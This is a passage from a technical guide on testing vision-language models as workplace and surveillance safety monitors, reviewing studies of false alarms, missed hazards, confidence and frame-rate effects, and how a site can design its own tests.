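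That still leaves false alarms on 42% of the far scenes. The method changed none of InternVL's answers, and it relies on a probe that doesn't work on ordinary photographs, so it isn't a remedy that a site could install. It does support Zhou's account of the cause, because the gain disappeared when the push did not depend on the probe.

### Prompts, larger models and other sites

Zhou doubts that better prompts will be enough, because blanking out words in the prompt made the false alarms worse or left them about the same. But this doesn't test a better-worded prompt, and two other studies suggest that wording can matter a good deal.

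Sahraoui (2025), in *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, tested ten rewordings of the question about protective equipment on ConstructionSite-10k. With these rewordings, the open 7-billion-parameter model Molmo reached 58.2% precision and 79.6% recall, compared with 20.4% and 76.4% for a GPT model. But a missing helmet is simpler to judge than a distance, so this result doesn't show that rewording a question can correct a co-occurrence bias.

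Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard or Anomaly?*, studied a related error, treating anything unusual as dangerous. Their example is a first responder who mistakes a red costume for blood. Each of their 610 computer-generated pictures is safe, unusual, hazardous, or both unusual and hazardous. The prompt defined a hazard and an anomaly and asked for a separate verdict on each. The researchers compared a step-by-step prompt with one that included four solved examples.

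They report precision and recall. The test used equal numbers of all four kinds of picture, so half the pictures were hazardous, which makes it possible to calculate specificity from precision and recall. The table gives approximate values for four of the six models (July 2026).

| Model | Step by step: recall | Step by step: specificity | Four examples: recall | Four examples: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
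| Ministral, 3 billion | 98% | 37% | 79% | 74% |
| Ministral, 14 billion | 99% | 34% | 83% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1, size unpublished | 97% | 60% | 90% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, size unpublished | 96% | 64% | 88% | 81% |

The two commercial models raised fewer false alarms than the small ones, but adding examples to the prompt made a bigger difference than changing the model. Every model also missed more hazards with the examples, so much of the improvement may reflect a stricter threshold for reporting hazards.

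A larger model can raise more false alarms than a small one. *SAFEBUILD-BENCH* (Cui, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters on pictures from Chinese building sites. Kimi-K2.5, the largest model, had the best overall score, about 61 out of 100. When asked to describe the hazard in 1,114 pictures, or to confirm that there was none, Kimi-K2.5 failed badly on 304 and Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion parameters, on 495.

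About 350 of the small model's failures were missed hazards, and the breakdown of its failures implies at most 41 false alarms in safe scenes. Kimi-K2.5, the larger model, did better overall but raised about 94 false alarms in safe scenes, more than twice as many. In about 158 other cases, it described a plausible hazard that didn't meet the experts' criteria. The comparison covers only two models, and GPT-4o did the grading, although it agreed with human graders on about 90% of a sample of 60.

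*InspecSafe-V1* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected footage from 41 inspection robots at working industrial sites, including tunnels and power facilities, and tested models on 1,250 frames, 999 of them normal. GPT-5.2 (size unpublished, January 2026) wrongly flagged more than 30% of the normal frames as abnormal. That is at least 300 false alarms, so even if it had caught all 251 abnormal frames, fewer than half of its alerts would have been correct.

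Liu and colleagues attribute most of the models' false alarms to harsh light, reflections, shadows and airborne particles. These are errors of perception, which suggests that the main cause of false alarms depends on the hazard. A model looking for smoke or leaking oil can mistake a bright reflection for either, whereas a model judging the distance between two large, obvious objects is more likely to err out of habit. Some models also misidentified the setting. GLM-4.6, for example, mistook coal-handling areas for chemical plants and then applied the wrong safety standards.

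Model size alone didn't predict accuracy on these frames. Within the Qwen3-VL family, a version trained to reason before answering was about eight percentage points more accurate than the ordinary version and raised fewer false alarms, though it would probably take longer to answer.

Zhou's detailed diagnosis is based on two small models, but a tendency to over-report hazards also appears in much larger ones. Nobody seems to have repeated the near-and-far test on a larger model, or any of these tests on the leading models of autumn 2026, so a buyer of one of those leading models can't assume either that the problem is still as bad or that it has gone.

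### Invented events in video

A model that receives video can also invent events. For example, it might report a fight after seeing a few frames of two people standing close together in a car park. *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* (2026), whose experiments included video models with 7 billion parameters, links such errors to language priors, which are patterns the model has learned about what usually happens. This is much the same tendency as in the excavator example.

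*Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) uses two public test sets to measure hallucination. Of the 397 videos in EventHallusion, 109 show rare events throughout and 193 alternate between rare and common events, so a model that relies on expectation will describe the wrong thing. The other 95 come with questions that suggest an event the video doesn't contain. VideoHallucer pairs a basic question with one designed to draw out an invented answer, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

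Scoring by pairs, with credit only when both answers are right, is worth copying. If the right answers are one yes and one no, a model that always answers yes gets half of the single questions right but none of the pairs. On Zhou's near and far pictures, Qwen scores 13% by this rule and InternVL scores zero.

These collections aren't about safety, so their scores don't show how often a monitor will report a fall or break-in that didn't happen. Their misleading questions are still highly relevant, because a monitor's prompt is also a leading question. A surveillance system that asks "Is there a fight?" about every frame suggests a fight thousands of times a day, though there is almost never one, so the test should run the real prompt on hours of uneventful footage. Tests of accident detection also need clips in which two unrelated things happen close together, such as a forklift stopping while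 someone nearby kneels to tie a shoe. *VERHallu* (2026) tests for invented relations between events, the error these clips would expose.

### Building the test set

A test for false alarms needs several kinds of footage from the site's own camera, run with the same prompt and frame rate used in normal operation. The table applies this to the forklift aisle specified earlier, where the monitor must warn when a person and a moving truck are on course to come too close.

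| Footage | In the forklift aisle | What frequent alerts suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Empty scene | No people or trucks; low sun, wet floor, dust, night lighting | Misperception, or a prompt that invites alerts |
| One object removed | A moving truck without people; people without a truck | One object is enough to trigger an alert |
| Matched safe scene | The same person and truck, moving apart or passing at a safe distance | Misjudged position or movement, or co-occurrence bias |
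| Matched hazard | The same truck, with a dummy in the person's clothes on a collision course | The monitor detects the hazard, provided it stays silent on the matched safe scene |

The matched safe scenes matter most, and general footage contains too few of them. Staging them is probably easier than editing pictures, since only 80 of Zhou's first 500 edited pairs were usable. The light, clothing and camera should stay the same within a pair, and some safe scenes should lie just outside the limit. A person standing next to a parked truck is another good test, because the specification covers only moving trucks.

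When a matched safe scene sets off an alert, the tester can look for the cause by asking the model, in separate queries, which people and vehicles are visible, where they are and whether they are approaching each other. A wrong answer to the first question suggests misperception, and a wrong answer to either of the others suggests a misjudged relation. If all the answers are right and the model still reports a hazard, the likely cause is habit. The method is imperfect, since Qwen often failed to confirm workers whom the probe could detect in its activations, but it works with commercial models whose internals are closed.

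The alert rates also suggest that Qwen judged distance poorly. In Zhou's scenes, its alert rate rose from 11% to 76% when a distant worker appeared, then only to 85% when the worker came close. A monitor that judged distance properly would show a small first increase and a large second one.

Correct alerts need checking too, because the model may have invented the reason. For each alert, the model should name the object, its position and the danger, and a person should compare all three with the footage. If the model warns of a real forklift hazard but cites a non-existent oil spill as the reason, the alert counts as an invented hazard.

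Automatic measures of text similarity are a poor substitute for this check. In *Using Vision Language Models for Safety Hazard Identification in Construction* (2025), GPT-4o scored 0.877 on one such measure and Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) scored 0.850. The safety significance of that gap is hard to interpret because "the guardrail is missing" and "the guardrail is in place" share most of their words. If the check finds many invented hazards, giving the model retrieved safety rules and a checklist may reduce them, as Orooje (2026) found.

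The number of test scenes needed depends on how many false alarms the site can accept. The aisle's specification allows four false buzzers a shift. If people and trucks pass each other safely 200 times a shift, the monitor can raise false alarms on at most 2% of those encounters, even if it never errs on an empty aisle. When a test of $n$ independent scenes produces no false alarms, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that the monitor stays within 2% therefore takes about 150 safe encounters with no false alarms. These should involve different people, trucks and times of day, because 150 frames of the same encounter provide little more evidence than one.

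## Testing for missed hazards

A monitor that never raised an alert would pass every test for false alarms, so testers also have to count missed hazards. Overall accuracy doesn't show how many hazards a monitor misses. In November 2026, Farooq and colleagues tested three open VLMs on 34,912 labelled frames from mobile robots, of which 24,996 were safe. Answering "safe" for every frame would have been 71.6% accurate, and the best VLM result was 73.4%.

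Accuracy can also mislead when nearly every scene contains a hazard. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 500 pictures of roads in Bangladesh. Since 445 of the pictures showed a hazard, always answering "hazard" would score 89.0%, and the models scored between 88.0% and 89.2%. InternVL3, with 8 billion parameters, was the best at grading severity, with 61.2% accuracy, but it recognised none of the 58 scenes that the annotators had rated as highly severe. The annotators were four undergraduates who mostly worked on separate pictures, so some of their severity ratings are debatable, but disagreement alone would not easily explain why the model missed all 58.

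### The robot-navigation study

The 25 robot recordings consist of 15 of a robot moving among people indoors, three of PAL Robotics' TIAGo robot indoors and seven of a robot in outdoor crowds. Of the frames, 1,419 (4%) were unsafe and another 8,497 were "potentially unsafe", broadly meaning that the robot was close to something it could still avoid. Safe frames made up 91% of the first set and 48% of the outdoor crowd recordings. A model's accuracy can therefore differ between sites even if it classifies each type of frame equally well at both.

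Each model (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, with 7 to 8 billion parameters) ran with 16 lengths of video history, from 2 to 32 frames. It received either camera frames alone or camera frames with odometry (the robot's record of its own movement) and LiDAR (laser distance measurements). Always answering "safe" would score 71.6%. Of the 96 configurations, 77 scored lower than that, and the 19 that scored higher all used Qwen.

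The table shows Qwen's recall for each type of frame with 32 frames of history. The figure of about 84% can be calculated from the other published numbers.

| Frames | Number | Camera alone | Camera, odometry and LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 24,996 | 92% | about 84% |
| Potentially unsafe | 8,497 | 31% | 50% |
| Unsafe | 1,419 | 0% | at most 1% |
| Accuracy on all frames | 34,912 | 73.2% | 72.8% |

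A buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose the camera-only version, even though it misses far more of the potentially unsafe frames. The version with sensor readings catches half of them but raises about twice as many false alarms on safe frames.

Even 50% is poor, considering that the model received the robot's front laser readings. The researchers had derived the labels for the TIAGo recordings from those readings, so a simple distance rule applied to them would get almost every frame right. The hand-written rule is still the better tool for hazards that depend only on distance.

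No configuration detected more than 15 of the 1,419 unsafe frames, a recall of 1.06%. Farooq and colleagues suggest that the images may be blurred or blocked at the moment of contact. The prompt probably contributed too, because it limited "unsafe" to contact, collision, extreme proximity or an unavoidable crash, and a person half a metre away may not look like any of these. The labels came largely from other sensors, so in some frames the nearest person or obstacle may also have been outside the camera's view.

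A monitor that raises an alert on both "potentially unsafe" and "unsafe" would still respond to an unsafe frame with the milder label, so this result doesn't mean it would stay silent in 99% of dangerous moments. A test with several danger levels should therefore report both how often the model chose the right level and how often it raised any alert.

### Warnings before the unsafe moment

Farooq and colleagues treated "potentially unsafe" as the warning and checked whether it came before each of 86 unsafe events. They chose 24 configurations for this test from the earlier classification results, and the table shows five of them. A warning counted as actionable if it gave the robot at least the minimum time it needed, but no more than five seconds beyond that.

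| Model and input | Actionable | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 camera frames | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 camera frames | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| InternVL, 30 frames with sensor readings | 17 | 51 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen, 6 frames with sensor readings | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |
| Qwen, 32 frames with sensor readings | 14 | 42 | 10 | 20 |

Two InternVL configurations gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events (98%), but no configuration gave an actionable warning for more than 19 events (22%). With an allowance of one second instead of five, the best result fell to nine events.

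A monitor can easily achieve high coverage without predicting anything, because the figure doesn't count warnings that no unsafe event followed. A program that warned at random on 8% of frames, which is Qwen's false-alarm rate on safe frames with the camera alone, would warn at least once in the 30 frames before 92% of events. This comparison is rough because real warnings come in runs. A tester should also measure how often the monitor warns during equally long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. If the two rates are similar, the coverage is not evidence that the monitor can predict unsafe events.

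With six camera frames, InternVL missed only two events but labelled 46% of all frames wrongly. It may well have missed so few events because it warned often. Qwen's most accurate configuration with sensor readings missed 20 events, more than twice as many as the same model with six frames. A configuration chosen for its accuracy is therefore not necessarily the best at warning of hazards.

### Whether low confidence reveals a miss

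Sending a model's low-confidence answers to a reviewer can catch missed hazards only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Farooq and colleagues measured the correlation between whether the model was right and the probability it gave to its chosen answer, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

For Qwen, the correlation between confidence and correctness was between 0.19 and 0.35 in every configuration, so its confidence gives some indication of whether an answer is right. LLaVA's correlation ranged from 0.06 to 0.29. InternVL's was about −0.5 with 26 to 32 camera frames, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. A reviewer who checked only InternVL's low-confidence answers in that range would tend to miss its errors.

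Qwen also had the lowest calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy), followed by LLaVA and InternVL. That ranking doesn't show that Qwen's confidence is reliable enough to act on. Most of the frames were safe, so the correlation may largely reflect ordinary scenes that were easy to classify. A more useful test would take only the frames that the monitor labeled safe and check whether the missed hazards are concentrated among those with the lowest confidence.

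The study has only 86 unsafe events, so a difference of three or four between configurations means little. It tested all three models with one prompt and without any training for the task. Qwen2.5-VL already had a successor when the study appeared, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with newer or larger models.

### Near-silence on surveillance footage

*Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) found an even stronger tendency not to raise an alarm. In March 2026, the researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (size unpublished) on two public surveillance datasets, ShanghaiTech and CHAD. They cut the footage into clips of one, two or three seconds and counted a clip as anomalous if any frame in it was. The model had to answer 1 for an anomaly or 0 for normal behaviour.

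The researchers used 13 prompts, one written by a person and 12 by chatbots. Each prompt had a generic version, which asked about unusual or unsafe behaviour, and a version that added the collection's list of anomalies, such as fighting and theft. With the generic prompts, the model was nearly always right when it raised an alert, but it rarely raised one. Recall was below 10% in 37 of 39 combinations of prompt and clip length on ShanghaiTech, and never exceeded 17% on CHAD.

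Yao and colleagues compare prompts by the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The score is high only if precision and recall are both high. With 100% precision and 4.5% recall, for example, it is $2 \times 1 \times 0.045 / 1.045$, or about 0.09, whereas their ordinary average is 0.52. The table shows the best result for each collection next to the result for the same prompt without the list.

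| Footage and prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech, 3-second clips, generic | 100% | 4.5% | 0.09 |
| ShanghaiTech, 3-second clips, anomalies named | 81% | 53% | 0.64 |
| CHAD, 2-second clips, generic | 93% | 2.1% | 0.04 |
| CHAD, 2-second clips, anomalies named | 90% | 34% | 0.48 |

An F1 of 0.64 is not a good result for a safety monitor. If half the clips in a test contained a hazard, a monitor that raised an alert on every clip would score 0.67. F1 also weights precision and recall equally, although missing a fight is usually worse than checking a screen unnecessarily. F1 is useful for comparing prompts on the same footage, but a specification should set separate limits for missed hazards and false alarms.

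Naming the anomalies helped with nearly every prompt, but unevenly. With the human-written prompt, recall rose 31 percentage points on three-second ShanghaiTech clips and fell one point on CHAD. Yao and colleagues conclude that the model detected the events but was not confident enough to report them unless the prompt named them. That is plausible, but the model may also have applied a different definition of an anomaly. As they point out, running may be normal in a park and suspicious in a restricted area, and a generic prompt doesn't specify the setting.

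The list named the kinds of anomaly in the collection, so recall may be as low as before for anything a builder leaves off such a list. The study covers one inexpensive model, and no one seems to have repeated the test on the leading models of autumn 2026.

### Trained detectors and fine-tuned models

The best direct comparison with older methods is *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues, 2025). It compares several systems on the test videos from UCF-Crime, a public collection of crime videos and normal footage. Of these test videos, 140 contain a crime or accident. The systems include PEL4VAD, a trained detector; LAVAD, which uses one model to describe the frames and another to judge the descriptions; and VERA, which guides a VLM with questions refined beforehand. The counts and specificities below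 are calculated from the published rates.

| System | Abnormal videos caught, of 140 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| PEL4VAD, trained detector | 125 (89%) | 85% |
| InternVL3, 2 billion, fine-tuned | 120 (86%) | 98% |
| InternVL3, 2 billion, not fine-tuned | 15 (11%) | 100% |
| LAVAD, no training | 106 (76%) | 79% |
| VERA, refined questions | 137 (98%) | 33% |

Before fine-tuning, the model flagged almost nothing. After fine-tuning on 1,610 videos from the same collection, it caught roughly as many crimes as the trained detector. It is much less clear which of the two is better, because five videos are too few to show a difference in recall and the specificities aren't strictly comparable. The published rates are consistent with 150 normal videos for the older systems but only 112 for InternVL3.

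These tests were also easier than live monitoring. Each system gave one verdict on a whole video, and the VLM received at most 32 frames of it. A live monitor has to detect a crime while it is happening, on a camera whose footage was not used in training. A buyer should ask for a fine-tuned model's recall on sites that contributed no training footage.

Many surveillance studies don't report recall. *Anomaly-Guided Observation and Two-Level Semantic Feedback for Training-Free Video Anomaly Analysis* (2026), for example, reports an AUC of 86.25% on UCF-Crime. AUC measures how reliably a system ranks abnormal footage above normal footage. A site can't tell from it how many hazards the system would miss, because that depends on the alert threshold.

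### What people miss

People miss many hazards too, so a fair test of a monitor also tests the people it would assist or replace. In *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers*, Uddin, Albert and colleagues (2020) showed 287 American construction workers two photographs each, from a set of 16 building-site photographs in which safety professionals had identified 115 hazards of the types studied. The results varied widely by hazard type, which an overall average would have hidden. The workers noticed just over 60% of the hazards involving gravity, such as falls, and 44% of the electrical ones, but about 15% of the pressure hazards, 8% of the chemical ones and 5% of those involving radiation.

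People can also miss things in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, asked 171 people to watch camera footage and describe anything suspicious. During a quarrel and a bicycle theft, a woman appeared for nine seconds, either leaving a parcel on the ground or wearing a pirate costume. Of the viewers, 55% missed the parcel and 79% missed the pirate. Soldiers who regularly monitored cameras did no better than students and university staff. In a pilot, all 20 participants knew what to look for and spotted the woman, so she was clearly visible.

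People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, cited by Näsholm and colleagues, people searching simulated luggage missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. A guard will therefore miss a smaller share of incidents in test footage full of them than on an ordinary night.

Detection also depends on how many screens a person watches. *Looking for trouble* describes an older prison study in which observers detected 83% of suspicious events with four monitors, 84% with nine and 64% with sixteen. It is uncertain whether people get worse during a long shift. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that only four studies have examined this in real work. One found a decline among radar operators after 30 to 45 minutes, while another found no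 decline.

Few studies test people and models on the same material. In the warehouse test described earlier, students and a safety specialist beat the leading models of September 2026 on fine visual details. *MotoVerse* (2026) compared people and models at predicting what motorcyclists and other riders would do next in dense traffic. On the same 50 clips, people were right 79% of the time and the best fine-tuned model 54%. The manoeuvres were ordinary, though, so the gap doesn't show how many hazards people or models would miss.

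*Cross-Cultural Safety Judgments in Child Environments* (Anemeta and Rzepka, 2025) compared people with Gemini and GPT models on photographs of homes and schools. People and models named obvious dangers such as scissors in much the same terms, but people more often wanted to remove the object, while the models tended to recommend supervision. Agreement on the dangers that both report gives little information about the ones they miss. The most useful human baseline for a site is its own guards or safety officers watching the test footage with their usual number of screens and other duties.

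### Why some tests find silence and others constant alarm

Gemini did not flag most anomalies in surveillance footage, whereas InternVL flagged every picture in Zhou's excavator test. These results are compatible because the wording of the question, the type of scene and the available answers can all change a model's danger score or the threshold for an alert.

Prompt wording alone can greatly change how many hazards a model catches. With a short instruction, InternVL3 with 8 billion parameters caught 108 of the 140 abnormal videos in the test by Borodin and colleagues. When the prompt included solved examples, it caught 46. The 2-billion-parameter version fell from 48 to one. False alarms dropped to zero for both models, so the examples had made them much less likely to report anything at all.

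Examples don't always have this effect. In *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025), four small open models described UCF-Crime footage, and a separate text classifier turned the descriptions into labels. Adding examples raised the false-alarm rate of Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) from 22% to 69%, but cut that of VideoLLaMA 3 (7 billion) from 20% to 5%. So a builder can't predict whether adding examples will raise or lower the false-alarm rate, and has to rerun both the false-alarm test and the missed-hazard test after every prompt edit.

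The scene also affects whether a model reports a hazard. A picture of an excavator suggests danger even if nothing has happened, unlike a picture of people walking across a campus. Indukuri and colleagues, whose models missed few hazards but raised many false alarms when reasoning step by step, used pictures based on disasters, weapons and building sites, and a prompt that mentioned helping first responders. The available answers affect the results too. The robot study suggests that models given the option of "potentially unsafe" use it in place of "unsafe".

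Two recall figures are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate. If a new prompt raises recall from 50% to 80% while false alarms double, it may only have lowered the threshold for reporting a hazard. To find out, the tester can adjust the old version's threshold until it produces as many false alarms as the new one, then compare what each misses. This may be impossible with a commercial model that returns only a word, in which case the tester has to report both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate for every prompt.

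### Measuring recall at a site

Measuring recall requires a list of hazards that occurred, and ordinary footage contains too few of them. For the forklift aisle specified earlier, the site can stage approaches that put a dummy and a forklift on a collision course. The tester should report results separately for each of the following conditions.

- **Type of hazard:** a person in front of the truck, behind it or beside it, an extra rider, and a load above 1.8 m. Severity belongs here too, since Al Maruf and colleagues found a model that missed every severe case.
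- **Distance from the camera:** the near end, the middle and the far end of the aisle.
- **Lighting:** daylight, night lighting and low sun.
- **Occlusion:** the person in full view, and half hidden by a rack or pallet.

*It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) examined a safety score in simulated driving. The score came from CLIP, an older model that measures how well a picture matches a text. It reacted most when hazards were far away or nothing was ahead, and its reaction to near hazards was indistinguishable from no reaction. A real hazard detector would react most to near hazards. Only breaking down the results by distance could reveal this problem.

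The specification for the aisle allows one missed or late warning in ten. If late warnings are ignored, the site needs 29 staged approaches without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one in ten. With one miss, the test needs 46 approaches, and with two, 61. Testing every combination of three distances, three kinds of lighting and two degrees of occlusion would take 18 × 29 = 522 approaches for a single type of hazard. A smaller plan changes one condition at a time and also tests the worst combination. The results below are invented.

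| Condition | Caught, of 29 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Near, daylight, full view | 29 | 100% |
| Middle of the aisle | 29 | 100% |
| Far end | 27 | 93% |
| Night lighting | 26 | 90% |
| Low sun | 25 | 86% |
| Half hidden | 23 | 79% |
| Far end, at night, half hidden | 11 | 38% |

The pooled recall of 84% describes none of the conditions well. Only the first two rows meet the requirement with the intended confidence. At the far end, the monitor missed two of 29, but the true miss rate could be as high as 20%. The last row matters most, because the driver would also find it hard to see somebody half hidden at the far end of a dark aisle.

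Counting clips instead of events can change the result considerably. A 30-second fight fills ten three-second clips. If a monitor caught 4.5% of such clips, and its errors were independent, it would notice about 37% of these fights. That estimate is optimistic, because whatever hides the fight in one clip often hides it in the next. The tester should count each event once and record how long it lasted, because a monitor has fewer chances to catch a one-second fall than a longer event.

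Unusable replies count as misses. In the test by Borodin and colleagues, Video-LLaVA (7 billion parameters) scored 1.6% accuracy on a yes-or-no question when the prompt included examples. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model probably rarely returned a valid answer. The test should also include any processing the site applies to its footage, such as face blurring. When Benschop and colleagues blurred faces in videos of fights and normal activity, accuracy fell by 2 to 5 percentage points in all four models and false alarms rose by 2 to 10.5 points.

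Staged hazards can't cover everything, so the site also needs a check on real footage. Reviewing the alerts won't reveal a miss, because a missed hazard produces no alert. Somebody has to watch a random sample of the silent hours, or the site can compare the monitor with an independent source such as inspectors' reports. If the two sources find $n_1$ and $n_2$ hazards and $m$ of these are the same, a standard estimate of the total is

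$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

In the four-month mine trial described earlier, the monitor found 89 violations and the inspectors found 32, with 25 in common. The estimated total is 89 × 32 / 25, or about 114 violations. Together they found 96, so they missed about 18. The formula assumes that violations the inspectors overlook are no harder for the monitor to find than any others. Bad light and blocked views make violations harder for both to find, so the real total was probably higher.

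## Testing whether the monitor perceives events over time

A monitor can miss a brief hazard because none of the frames that reached the model showed it, or because the frames showed it but the model failed to use their order, the speed of the movement or the number of changes. A tester needs to know which happened, because a higher frame rate fixes the first problem but may not fix the second.

### The chance that a frame catches the event

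Suppose software samples one frame every $s$ seconds and an event lasts $d$ seconds. The event can start at any point in the sampling cycle, so the wait until the next frame is equally likely to be any length between 0 and $s$. A frame catches the event if that wait is no longer than $d$:

$$P(\text{at least one frame}) = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{s}\right)$$

At one frame per second, a 0.2-second event appears in a frame one time in five. At five frames per second, it always does.

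One frame may still not reveal what happened. A still of a box in mid-air can look much like a still of a box in somebody's hands, and a still of a forklift shows neither its speed nor its direction of travel. Two frames show how far something moved. It takes three to show that it sped up or turned. The number of frames that fall within an event is always $d/s$ rounded up or down, so the chance of getting at least $k$ of them is

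$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ frames}) = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{d}{s} - (k-1)\right)\right)$$

The durations in the table are illustrative, except for the 0.6 seconds a load takes to fall from 1.8 m, the height limit in the warehouse rules described earlier.

| Event | One frame, at 1 per second | Three frames, at 1 per second | Three frames, at 5 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt, 0.2 s | 20% | 0% | 0% |
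| Falling load, 0.6 s | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Swerve, 1.5 s | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Slow tilt of a load, 2.5 s | 100% | 50% | 100% |

A warning light that flashes once a second will look permanently on or off if the monitor samples one frame a second. If the monitor processes frames in back-to-back windows of $L$ seconds, it will also split an event of duration $d$ between two windows with probability $d/L$, so three-second windows would split a 1.5-second swerve half the time. Overlapping the windows by at least the length of the event avoids this.

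### Brief events and the frames that show them

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured both problems on the same videos in *Moment-Video*. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who tested footage from inspection robots.) They collected 1,000 videos and for each wrote one question whose answer depends on a brief event, such as how many plastic caps a worker removed. The subjects include factory work, sport, animals, video games and screen recordings. For 300 of the questions, annotators timed the 609 events that a viewer had to see to answer, and half of these lasted 0.54 seconds or less.

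People answered 84% of a sample of the questions correctly. Of 34 models tested in 2026, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro (size unpublished) scored highest, at 39.6%. That score depended heavily on how ByteDance's service selects frames, which the company doesn't disclose. When the researchers supplied the frames themselves, one per second up to a maximum of 64, the same model scored 24.0%. A buyer who tests a model through one interface and deploys it through another may therefore get very different accuracy.

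Raising the frame rate helped the two Gemini models much more than the two Qwen models. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model | 1 per second | 5 per second | 8 per second | 16 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, size unpublished | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.3 | 36.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, size unpublished | 26.9 | 36.2 | 37.0 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 24.1 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 25.7 |
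| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.6 | 27.1 |

To find out why the scores stayed so low, two reviewers examined the frames that five of the models had received for the 300 timed questions. The necessary evidence was visible for only 42% to 44% of the events at one frame per second, and for 90% to 97% at eight. Given the published durations, the sampling formula predicts that one frame per second would catch roughly 55% to 60% of the events, so some frames must have caught an event without showing it clearly.

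Sampling more frames per second changed the main cause of error for GPT-5.4 (size unpublished) from missing evidence to failure to use the evidence available. At one frame per second, it got 233 of the 300 questions wrong, and the frames contained enough evidence to answer only 40 of those. At eight frames per second, it still got 202 wrong, although the frames contained enough evidence to answer 163 of them.

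A tester can use the same kind of review to estimate what a higher frame rate would gain. If the frames are sufficient for a share $c$ of events, and the model is right at a rate $r_1$ when they are and $r_0$ when they aren't, its overall rate is

$$R = c\,r_1 + (1-c)\,r_0$$

For GPT-5.4 at one frame per second, $c$ was 0.22, $r_1$ was 0.38 and $r_0$ was 0.18. With $c$ raised to 0.84, its value at eight frames per second, the calculation predicts 35% correct, and the model scored 33%. For Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, the same calculation predicts 34%, but the model scored 27%. The newly visible events may have been harder, or the extra frames may have made the important frames harder to pick out, so the estimate is best treated as optimistic.

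Liu and colleagues also shuffled the frames. Qwen3.6 (27 billion parameters) still correctly answered about 29% of questions about whether something had happened, but its correct counts fell from 21% to 11%. The model seems to recognise many events from single frames, without using their order. That is good enough for detecting smoke, but a monitor needs the order of the frames to tell whether a forklift is approaching or departing.

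The 121 industrial questions are the closest to a safety monitor's work. People correctly answered 92.5% of the sample they were given. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 18% at one frame per second to 38% at eight, and GPT-5.4's rose from 5% to 20%, although GPT-5.4 never received more than 50 frames. A factory that runs either model at one frame per second could try a higher frame rate, if it can accept the extra cost and delay.

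### The same scene with different timing

A model can often guess what happened in a video from the setting. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes that shortcut with 600 pairs of videos averaging 8.5 seconds. The two videos in a pair show the same people, objects and background, but the events differ. For example, a man might open a door in one and close it in the other, or open it quickly in one and slowly in the other. Each pair comes with two questions whose answers swap between the videos. A model gets credit only if it answers both questions correctly for both videos, which random guessing would achieve 6.3% of the time.

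The table gives the percentage of pairs that each of four models got right in early 2026. People got 98.2% right. The last three columns cover pairs that differ in only one respect, tested at one frame per second.

| Model | All, 1 per second | All, 5 per second | All, 10 per second | Speed | Direction | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, size unpublished | 48.2 | 56.2 | 49.7 | 57.1 | 24.3 | 27.8 |
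| GPT-5, size unpublished | 46.3 | 51.0 | 49.3 | 21.4 | 40.0 | 30.6 |
| Molmo2, 8 billion | 31.2 | 31.7 | 29.2 | 10.7 | 27.1 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion | 25.8 | 35.0 | 26.5 | 3.6 | 20.0 | 13.9 |

All four models did best at five frames per second and worse at ten. At one frame per second, the small Molmo2 beat a Qwen model about 30 times its size, so size is again a poor guide to performance. Gemini was much better than GPT-5 at judging speed but worse at judging direction. The percentages imply only about 28 pairs for speed and 70 for direction, which is too few for a site to choose a model on these columns alone. The results are still a good reason to test speed and direction separately.

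GPT-5 fell to 3.0% with shuffled frames and to 4.5% with a single random frame, both below chance, so the pairs do require information about time. The strict scoring makes the models look worse than a monitor's user would find them, since Gemini 3 Pro answered 76% of the individual questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on newer models.

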